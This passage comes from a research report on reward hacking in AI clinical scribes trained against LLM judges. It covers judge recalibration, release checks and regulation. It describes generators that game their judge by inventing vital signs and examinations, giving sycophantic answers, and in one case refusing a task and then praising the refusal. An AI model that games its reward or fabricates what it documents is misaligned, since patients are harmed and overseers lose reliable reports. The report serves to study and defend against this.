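The last term is the variance of the gap between the expert's grade and the recalibrated judge's grade, across the kind of notes the experts graded. A constant gap has zero variance and does no harm in training.

The coverage factor, C, is the largest ratio, across all possible notes, of how often a trained generator might write a note to how often the sampling method would pick it. In the earlier worked example, training raised the share of notes with invented vital signs from 1.6% to 81%. A sample from the base model would contain these notes about 50 times too rarely, so C would be at least 50. Any error that remains in the judge after recalibration could then do 50 times as much damage as the graded notes suggest.

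The envelope has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any sampling method. This follows from a theorem that Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987 for a problem in data compression.

The result assumes that the expert's scores and the recalibrated judge's scores are both close to the original judge's. This assumption limits how much their gaps from the original judge's scores vary on average across the judge-optimised model's notes, and how far the gaps for any two notes can differ. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this assumption.

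In the clinical experiment, the assumption holds because all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researchers set the limits wide enough to allow any of them. But such wide limits make the guarantee very weak. By the paper's formulas, an acceptance rate of 80% with the settings they used implies a coverage factor of at least 390 million. Regret can't exceed 2 on this scale, so the guarantee would be informative only if the recalibrated judge matched the expert almost perfectly. The theory gives developers a reason to prefer one sampling method over another, but they can't use it to show that a particular judge is safe.

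### How many labels did the sycophancy task need?

The sycophancy task is the cleanest test of the theory because recalibration was exact. Whenever an answer was labelled, the researchers replaced the judge's score with the true one. The task had 58 questions with two answers each, so 116 labels would correct every score. The table gives the results for the larger judge at β = 4. Without labels, optimising against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

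| Source of the labelled answers | Error rate after 256 draws | Draws needed to collect all 116 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-optimised model | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Sampling from the base model took about 32 times as many draws as sampling from the envelope, as the theory predicts. If K overrated answers together make up a share ε of the base model's output, envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K draws, and sampling from the base model needs 1/ε times as many. Here ε was 3.1%, so the predicted ratio is about 32.

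However, counting draws exaggerates the saving in expert time, because nobody needs to grade the same answer twice. With 58 different answers labelled, the error rate was still much lower for the envelope's answers (19.4%) than for the base model's (36.9%). But the procedure did not use the fact that an expert who confirms one of two answers also shows that the other is wrong.

Clinical notes rarely repeat, so correcting one note's score is useless by itself. Expert labels help only if whoever revises the rubric can turn them into rules that also work for other notes.

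### What happened to the clinical notes?

GPT-5.6 Terra, the stronger model standing in for physicians, graded eight envelope notes from the same eight visits used in the ordinary revision. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the rubric following the same instructions. The table pools three runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Updates | Reference quality | Severe fabrications | Quality compared with the ordinary revision |
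|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 (0.608–0.693) | 1.6% (0.0–4.7%) | – |
| 32 | 0.659 (0.622–0.695) | 0.5% (0.0–2.1%) | −0.004 (−0.055 to 0.042) |
| 64 | 0.666 (0.628–0.700) | 2.1% (0.0–6.2%) | +0.078 (0.051 to 0.105) |
| 128 | 0.658 (0.607–0.702) | 1.0% (0.0–4.2%) | +0.095 (0.049 to 0.150) |

After 128 updates with the ordinary revision, 19.8% of notes contained severe fabrications and quality was 0.563. No run with the envelope revision produced more than three severe fabrications in 64 notes.

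However, quality only rose from 0.651 to 0.658, which is well within the noise. The repaired judge made training harmless by Terra's standard, but we can't tell whether training improved the notes.

The run with older Qwen2.5 models gave a similar result. Claude's average score rose from 12.36 to 12.62 out of 18, and severe fabrications fell from 0.81% of notes to 0.19%, or three in 1,600. But 65.3% of the notes still contained a substantive fabrication, down from 71.9% before training. These figures come from a single training run.

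### Did the envelope itself help?

Unlike the ordinary revision, envelope sampling draws notes from a judge-optimised model and favours notes that model is less likely to write. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried grading plain samples from the judge-optimised model, and envelope samples with a lower acceptance rate, which departs further from plain sampling. All figures are for 64 updates and 192 notes.

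| Notes graded before training | Reference quality | Severe fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.589 | 29 |
| Judge-optimised model, plain samples | 0.680 | 1 |
| Envelope, 80% accepted | 0.666 | 4 |
| Envelope, 50% accepted | 0.630 | 11 |

Plain samples did at least as well as the envelope on every measure, and their notes had about one fewer unsupported claim each (3.56 versus 4.62). The differences in quality and severe fabrications could be chance, especially as the plain and 80% methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common. But there is no sign that the reweighting helped, and the strongest reweighting gave the worst result of the three. Nearly all the benefit seems to come from using a judge-optimised model.

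The reweighting should matter more when a judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation, a judge gave four bad outputs undeserved rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimised model produced almost nothing but the first, so plain samples from it left the other three errors in place. With 64 labels, the envelope removed nearly all of the regret.

Clinical notes may rarely work like this, because one note can contain many errors. The note with the invented blood pressure of 120/80 was one of the eight envelope notes that Terra graded in the first run. Anyone checking it would have seen several of the judge's weaknesses at once.

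Strong reweighting can also be impractical. In the smallest version of the simulation, with five possible outputs, the accept-or-reject procedure would have needed about 13 million draws for each one it accepted. An alternative trains a model to produce envelope samples directly, but the researchers tested it only where they could list every possible output.

### Finding the error or penalising it enough?

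The Qwen2.5 run fits the explanation so far, that ordinary notes fail because they don't contain the error. The editor who saw ordinary notes added a penalty only to the item on the plan, while the editor who saw envelope notes added fabrication penalties to the items on history, vital signs, examination and results.

It fits the main experiment less well. In the first of the three runs, the rubric revised from ordinary notes already prohibited invented vital signs. Sol had to justify every change by citing a disagreement in the eight notes, so one of those notes probably contained a milder version of the error.

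The two rubrics from that run differ more in the size of the penalty. Under the ordinary revision, invented numbers could earn 1 point, as much as an honest report that the vital signs were normal. The envelope revision gave 0 for any invented numbers but still allowed credit for the honest report. In all three runs, the envelope rubrics gave the minimum score for any invented numerical vital sign, while the ordinary rubrics capped or reduced the score.

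Sol may have written a harsher rule simply because it saw eight notes full of invented numbers rather than one or two doubtful values. In that case, better sampling still caused the improvement, but a developer who already suspected the problem could get much of the benefit by writing the harsher rule without any labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not train a generator against the ordinary rubric with only the penalty changed, so we don't know how much of the difference the harsher penalty explains.

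The advantage also depends on the random seed used in training. In that first run, after 64 updates, training with the envelope rubric led to no severe fabrications in 64 notes, while training with the ordinary rubric led to 13. The researchers then kept both rubrics and repeated only the training, with two new seeds. These runs produced 10 severe fabrications in 128 notes with the envelope rubric and 15 in 128 with the ordinary one. The envelope rubric's lead in quality was 0.070 with one seed and 0.011 with the other, which is indistinguishable from zero.

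The envelope rubric still leads to fewer severe fabrications over all three seeds, with 10 in 192 notes compared with 28. But 10 in 128 is about 8%, several times the base model's rate, so the rate of 1.0% after 128 updates probably makes the repair look more dependable than it is.

### How does this compare with repeated rounds of feedback?

The usual defence against reward hacking is to keep collecting human feedback. After each round of training, people compare outputs from the latest generator, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices before training the generator further. Grading plain samples from a judge-optimised model amounts to one round of this process.

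Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF on general instructions, with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, that model chose between two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Heavy training drove the generator's true score below zero in the first round, but the score stayed positive in later rounds. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

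If each comparison took a physician ten minutes, four rounds would take about 670 hours, while grading eight notes takes 80 minutes. This difference overstates the advantage of grading eight notes, because Wolf and colleagues trained small reward models that had to learn people's preferences from the comparisons alone, whereas a capable editor such as Sol can turn one example into a general rule. Repairing one serious flaw that the researchers built into a rubric is also much easier than finding everything wrong with a real judge.

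Two findings from repeated feedback are also useful for a single repair. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept the labels from all earlier rounds and restarted each round from the original generator. Generators that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Dandapanthula and colleagues also restarted from the base model, but each of their revisions used only one kind of note. Nobody has tested a mixture of ordinary and judge-optimised clinical notes, which might reveal both undeserved points and undeserved penalties.

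One round of expert labels may not be enough, because a repaired judge can have new weaknesses that notes written for the old judge don't reveal. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) checks for this problem by testing whether a correction learned from expert labels still holds for another system's outputs. In the experiments, an adversarial system failed the test.

### What changes when physicians supply the labels?

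Terra applied one standard to every note, and the theory assumes that each note has one true score. Physicians would often score the same note differently, so the developer has to define the true score, for example as the average of several physicians' scores.

Replacing unusually harsh or lenient graders may not help much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

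Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This is a reason to give graders of clinical notes the recording and the health record as well as the transcript.

Averaging several physicians' scores helps, but sometimes not enough. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three senior diabetes clinicians rated each piece of advice. The reliability (ICC) of their average rating for clinical accuracy was only 0.223. Reaching 0.7 would take about 25 clinicians by the standard formula. By contrast, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.867 among physicians grading AI summaries with the PDSQI-9. The carefully developed instrument probably helped, but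 the researchers had also deliberately varied the summaries' quality, which makes it easier for graders to agree on the better ones.

Disagreement among physicians is more dangerous in recalibration than in ordinary scoring. If they graded thousands of notes, their random differences would mostly cancel out. With eight labels, one physician's unusual opinion can become a rule in the rubric that the judge applies to every note in training.

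Physicians should mostly agree on whether anyone stated a blood pressure. They are more likely to disagree on how serious it is to write 120/80 after the doctor has called the vital signs normal, and the rubric gives 0 points or 1 depending on that seriousness. A developer could therefore ask them separately whether a statement has a source and how much it matters if it doesn't. It would also help if physicians wrote down their reasons. In the main experiment, Sol received Terra's explanation of each grade, and a score of 0.5 alone would not have shown what was wrong.

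A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between more notes and more graders per note. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under particular assumptions, labelling more items can be the better choice when the budget is large. Labelling more notes also makes it more likely that the sample includes a rare error. If 15 in 64 judge-optimised notes contain the error, eight notes with one grader each have an 88% chance of including an example, compared with 66% for four notes with two graders each.

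Extra graders are more useful once a disputed grade is about to change the rubric. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends assigning more people to items that graders are likely to disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas found that simple features of the text predicted physicians' disagreements only slightly better than chance, so a developer may have to wait for the first grades to learn which notes are disputed. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026), Khan, Khan and colleagues used a simple version of this approach. Two physicians scored each note, and whenever their scores for an item differed by two or more points out of five, they reviewed the note again and settled the difference.

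## What should be checked before and after an optimised model is used on patients?

An LLM judge can still have faults after experts have helped correct it, and a generator trained against it may have learned to exploit them. Before release, the developer therefore needs evidence about the quality of the notes beyond the judge's scores. Clinics using the scribe then need ways to notice errors that the release tests missed.

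### A second judge from another model family

The cheapest test before release is to compare notes from the base model and the judge-optimised model using a reference LLM judge that was not involved in training. GPT-5.6 Terra was the reference judge in the completeness experiment and exposed the invented vital signs.

The second judge should also grade without the training rubric. The panel in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues detected the decline in the medical answers only when it graded them without the rubric.

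A judge from another model family may still make the same mistakes as the one used in training. GPT-4.1 had no role in Liu and colleagues' training run, yet it rewarded essays in which the trained model refused the task and then praised its own refusal. Judges that grade a whole note at once also tend to overlook missing facts. A good result from the second judge is therefore only mildly reassuring, although a bad one is a good reason to stop.

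The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper calls for graders who are independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model, even when the grader is an LLM. By that standard, a company whose scribe runs on a GPT model couldn't use a GPT judge for its release test. Independence would remove a conflict of interest, but not the errors that unrelated models share.

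The second judge can also become unreliable if developers use it too often. For example, a developer might save 20 versions of the generator during training and release the one that the second judge rates highest. This is best-of-N selection applied to versions instead of drafts, and it favours whichever version best exploits the second judge's errors. The final test needs a judge that nobody has used to choose between versions.

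### Looking up every number

A short program can list the numbers in a note and search for each one in the transcript. It has to convert spoken numbers first, so that "one thirty-two over eighty-four" matches 132/84. If the scribe can read the health record, the program has to search there too.

This check would flag the invented vital signs from the completeness experiment, unless the same numbers appeared in the conversation. For example, if a patient mentioned being 72 years old, the check would miss an invented heart rate of 72, so the program should also compare what each number refers to.

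The check misses invented statements that contain no number, such as "heart sounds normal". It can also miss numbers that the scribe has misused. The Augnito note turned "about fifteen years" of smoking into "15 pack-years", and a simple search would find the fifteen and accept the claim. The check is also likely to raise false alarms, such as when a scribe correctly converts "yesterday" into a date.

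The evidence for using a simple program to check numbers is indirect, because Terra counted the invented vital signs and a program might do better or worse. A developer can test the program with little effort by running it on notes that clinicians have already checked.

Adding the check to the training reward would probably reduce invented numbers, but it would make the check less useful as a test. The generator could learn to write "blood pressure normal" when nobody had mentioned blood pressure, and the check would not flag it.

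### Blinded review with the recording

Clinicians should then compare notes from the base model and the judge-optimised model without knowing which is which. They need the recording to find omissions. Ideally, they listen to it and write down the important facts before reading either note. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts first helped an LLM judge detect omissions, and it seems likely to help people too.

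If a note describes a normal abdomen but nobody mentions the abdomen on the recording, the reviewers have to ask, preferably the same day, whether the doctor who saw the patient examined it.

How many notes they should review depends on how rare an error the developer wants to rule out. If a share p of notes contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

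$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 notes and no severe errors, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit rises if the reviewers find any:

| Severe errors found | Upper limit, 100 notes | Upper limit, 300 notes | Upper limit, 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

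Reviewing 300 notes at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or $15,000 at the $300 an hour that Croxford and colleagues assumed. Listening to every recording would add to that, but the cost would still be small for a company selling to hospitals.

Even with a limit of 1%, many notes could contain a severe error. Physicians in the randomised trial of DAX and Nabla used a scribe in about 15,000 visits over two months, and 1% of those would be 150 notes.

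The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The developer can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors in some of the notes. The developer should also attach a few false complaints to correct notes, to see whether the reviewers accept them.

The 300 notes have to come from 300 different visits that resemble the ones the scribe will handle. If 15 of them are from telephone consultations and none contains a severe error, the rate of severe errors for telephone consultations could still be as high as 18%. These consultations should have a larger sample because scribes sometimes invent examinations for them.

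The smaller the decline in note quality after training, the more notes it takes to detect. If training raises severe fabrications from 1.6% to 19.8%, as in the completeness experiment, about 50 notes from each model would show a statistically significant difference four times in five. If it only doubles the rate to 3.2%, the same test needs about 1,400 notes from each. Clinician review before release can reliably catch a very large increase, but most developers won't pay for enough review to catch a modest one.

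Shadow deployment, one of the options in the FDA's paper, can provide more realistic notes. The new scribe writes notes for real visits, but clinicians don't use them for care. The developer can then test the scribe with the accents, microphones and background noise at that hospital before any patient depends on it.

### What the clinician's signature catches

After release, a clinician is supposed to review every draft before it enters the record. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as a risk that hospitals should consider.

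Clinicians do catch errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used scribes. Of these users, 32% reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. The survey covers only errors that the doctors noticed, so it doesn't measure how many remained in the notes they signed.

Health professionals certainly miss some errors. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients in England, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several came from patients who found errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction.

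*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further Healthwatch cases reported in August. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had demyelination. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. People volunteered these accounts, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

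A clinician's signature is an especially weak defence against reward hacking, because training favours errors that look like good documentation. In the completeness experiment, clinicians would have had to catch 92% of the optimised model's severe fabrications just to bring the rate down to that of the base model's unreviewed drafts.

A hospital can test how well its clinicians catch errors in notes by showing them recorded practice visits, giving them drafts with planted errors and asking them to sign at their usual speed. The result would probably be too optimistic, since people read more carefully when they know it's a test. But if clinicians miss half the planted errors even then, the hospital shouldn't rely on their review to catch errors in real notes.

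### Edits as a quality signal

The software can record every change a clinician makes to a draft, which gives the vendor many human judgements at almost no cost. A sudden rise in deleted sentences after an update is a useful warning. A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because a clinician who leaves a draft unchanged may have found it correct or may not have read it.

Suppose clinicians correct 90% of conspicuous errors, such as a wrong name, but only 10% of invented normal findings. The old version of a scribe makes 10 conspicuous errors and invents 2 normal findings per 100 notes, so clinicians make about 9 corrections. The new version makes 2 conspicuous errors and invents 20 normal findings. Clinicians now make about 4 corrections, although total errors have risen from 12 to 22.

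If the vendor rewards the generator for drafts that clinicians leave unedited, hurried clinicians replace the faulty LLM judge, and the generator learns to make the errors they are least likely to correct. Edits also reflect personal style, since one doctor may rewrite every sentence into shorthand while another changes only the dose.

Clinicians' edits are more useful if the hospital also has somebody check a random sample of unedited notes against the recordings. The hospital should look separately at what clinicians changed, because deleting an examination from a note is more relevant to safety than rewording a sentence.

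### Which notes should people check again?

Clinicians can't recheck every note against its recording, but an LLM judge can pick out the suspicious ones. If 200 of 10,000 notes contain a severe error, and the judge flags 90% of the bad notes and 10% of the good ones, clinicians have to check 1,160 notes and will find 180 of the errors. About one flagged note in six is bad, compared with one in 50 in a random sample.

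The other 20 bad notes never reach a reviewer, so the hospital also needs to check some unflagged notes. If the judge catches 90% of errors, a random sample of 300 unflagged notes has about a 50% chance of containing a missed error. If it catches only half, the chance is about 97%. A sample with no missed errors is therefore decent evidence that the judge catches more than half of them, but not that it catches 90%.

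The choice of judge can greatly affect how many errors are found. Pakull and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B on cancer patients' letters, using the same detailed rules. The ordinary version found 90% of the major and critical errors, and the reasoning version found 62%. The reasoning version raised fewer false alarms, but for this purpose missing an error is usually worse than spending a few extra minutes on checking.

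The LLM judge used to train the generator is a poor choice for checking its notes, because the generator has learned to write notes that this judge scores highly, even when they are bad.

### Keeping a record of each grade

When a patient reports an error months later, the hospital needs to work out what went wrong. For each note, it should be able to find the version of the generator, the clinician's edits, and any automated grade, along with the judge's version, rubric and explanation. The Provenance resource in FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging medical data, can already hold much of this.

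These records let the hospital find other notes that the same version wrote and the same judge passed, though they don't prevent errors. Finding those notes depends on vendors disclosing version numbers, which Fox and colleagues couldn't get for their audit.

A grade is also hard to check once the recording is deleted, but hospitals have good privacy reasons to delete recordings quickly. As a compromise, they could keep a small random sample for longer, with patients' permission, and delete the rest on the usual schedule.

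### Why a buyer might want longer notes

In the US, a hospital's income can depend on what its notes contain. The payment for an office visit depends on either the time it took or the complexity of the medical decisions, and the note has to support the level claimed. Medicare also pays private insurance plans more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. An extra diagnosis in the note can be worth money whether the scribe inferred it or recorded something the doctor used to leave out.

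Since 2021, the billing level of an office visit has not depended on the number of body parts examined, so an invented abdominal examination adds little to the bill by itself. The financial incentive to exaggerate applies mainly to the assessment and plan. A generator trained on a judge as lenient as Augnito's could learn to add plans that make visits look more complex.

If a clinic's billing rises after it adopts an AI scribe, the notes may have become more accurate because they now include work that clinicians used to forget to record. To check, the clinic could ask professional coders to assign codes from a sample of recordings without seeing the notes, then compare these with the codes it billed. If the billed codes are higher, the scribe is probably embellishing.

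### The rules in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which scribes count as medical devices in Great Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) bases this on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. Software that suggests diagnoses, or that files notes and orders tests without review, is a device. If a clinician reviews the result, software is not a device when it only transcribes or summarises a visit, drafts a letter or matches codes to terms that somebody explicitly mentioned.

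A scribe that falls outside medical device law would stay outside it even if a bad round of training made it start inventing examinations, because unintended output doesn't by itself give a product a medical purpose. The MHRA does, however, name hallucination as a known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before relying on warnings.

Hospitals in England still have duties when a scribe isn't a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies a clinical safety standard to every digital product in the health service. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, to audit notes continually and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The July letter adds that contracts should give hospitals the right to audit performance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier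 updates its AI model. Such an update could introduce reward hacking into a product that had passed its earlier tests.

How well this works depends on each hospital. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, but suppliers certify themselves and local organisations are responsible for checking them. NHS England's requirements also don't fully match the MHRA's guidance. The procurement notice for the registry, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, still required Class I device status in a version dated the same day as that guidance.

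Neither the MHRA's test for device status nor NHS England's questions for suppliers covers whether the vendor trained its generator on a judge's score, or which rubric the judge used.

### The rules in the US and the EU

US law excludes many kinds of health software from the FDA's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says these exclusions include software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility" and software that serves as an electronic patient record. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive says most generative AI tools on the market stay in areas like these.

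The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives some idea of how device law applies to AI scribes. It includes patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can fall outside device law if they meet the guidance's other criteria. One criterion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for any recommendation. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies.

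This is the closest any of these US documents comes to disclosure, but it isn't binding, and it wouldn't apply to a scribe that counts as administrative support. A developer could also follow the guidance by giving a general account, without revealing its judge or rubric.

The August discussion paper doesn't change the rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for early feedback, with comments due by 19 October 2026. According to Innolitics, the paper notes that documentation tools may not be devices. It also suggests a voluntary file, which hospitals wouldn't see, where developers of general-purpose models could confidentially give the FDA details such as where their training data came from.

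The position in the EU is less clear. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* notes that the MHRA's guidance doesn't cover Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law, and suggests the exclusion may reflect uncertainty about how the EU will treat scribes.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. These duties, which don't yet apply, include documenting how the developer trained and tested the system, so that regulators can inspect it. Developers of new general-purpose models already have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. That summary could reveal something about the language model underneath a scribe, but not which LLM judge the scribe's developer later used to train it to write notes.

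A hospital that wants this information therefore has to ask for it in the contract. The most useful request is for results from a blinded comparison of the base and current models' notes on the same visits, repeated before each update. A vendor may reasonably refuse to share its rubric, but it has less reason to withhold evidence that training didn't make the notes worse.

### How strict should the rules be?

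One argument for light rules is that scribes help clinicians. In the survey of UK general practitioners, 80% of those using scribes reported spending less time on documentation, 70% reported a lower mental load and 55% rated the notes as better than their usual ones. *FDA's evolving view of what makes a 'breakthrough' device* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that a study of five US academic medical centres found only modest time savings, but that other studies found meaningful improvements in burnout. Burned-out doctors make mistakes and leave the profession, so delaying a tool that helps them can harm patients too.

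Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors, and AI scribes may be an improvement. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In its poll of 4,039 adults, 38% supported the government's rollout of scribes and 37% opposed it, while 69% said they would feel more comfortable if clinicians committed to checking the notes.

Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before release, which test one frozen version, and more on monitoring afterwards, which can catch problems that appear later. The firm earns its money helping companies get devices approved, but its argument fits the completeness experiment, where approval after 32 updates would have been little guide to how the generator behaved after 64.

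So far, few people seem to be monitoring AI scribes in use. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies of scribes, four of them randomised trials. The studies consistently reported satisfied clinicians but rarely audited accuracy, and almost none tracked or graded harm in routine use. A separate review from the University of Edinburgh, described by Medical Economics (2026), found 27 articles on how clinics were introducing scribes, 13 of them empirical studies.

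The Royal College of Physicians, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, objects that the British approach puts the burden on individual clinicians and hospitals. It also warns that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. In the MHRA's own examples, a scribe that summarises visits is not a device, but a scribe with identical functions becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the industry body techUK, welcomed the guidance for its clarity.

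If every scribe were classed as a medical device, UK law would require manufacturers to monitor their scribes after release and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which could reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice. But Class I devices don't need certification by an outside body, and incident reports depend on somebody noticing the error, so device status alone would do little about an invented blood pressure of 120/80 that everyone took for a real reading. Regulators could address reward hacking more directly by requiring vendors to repeat the blinded comparison at every update, whether or not a scribe counts as a device.
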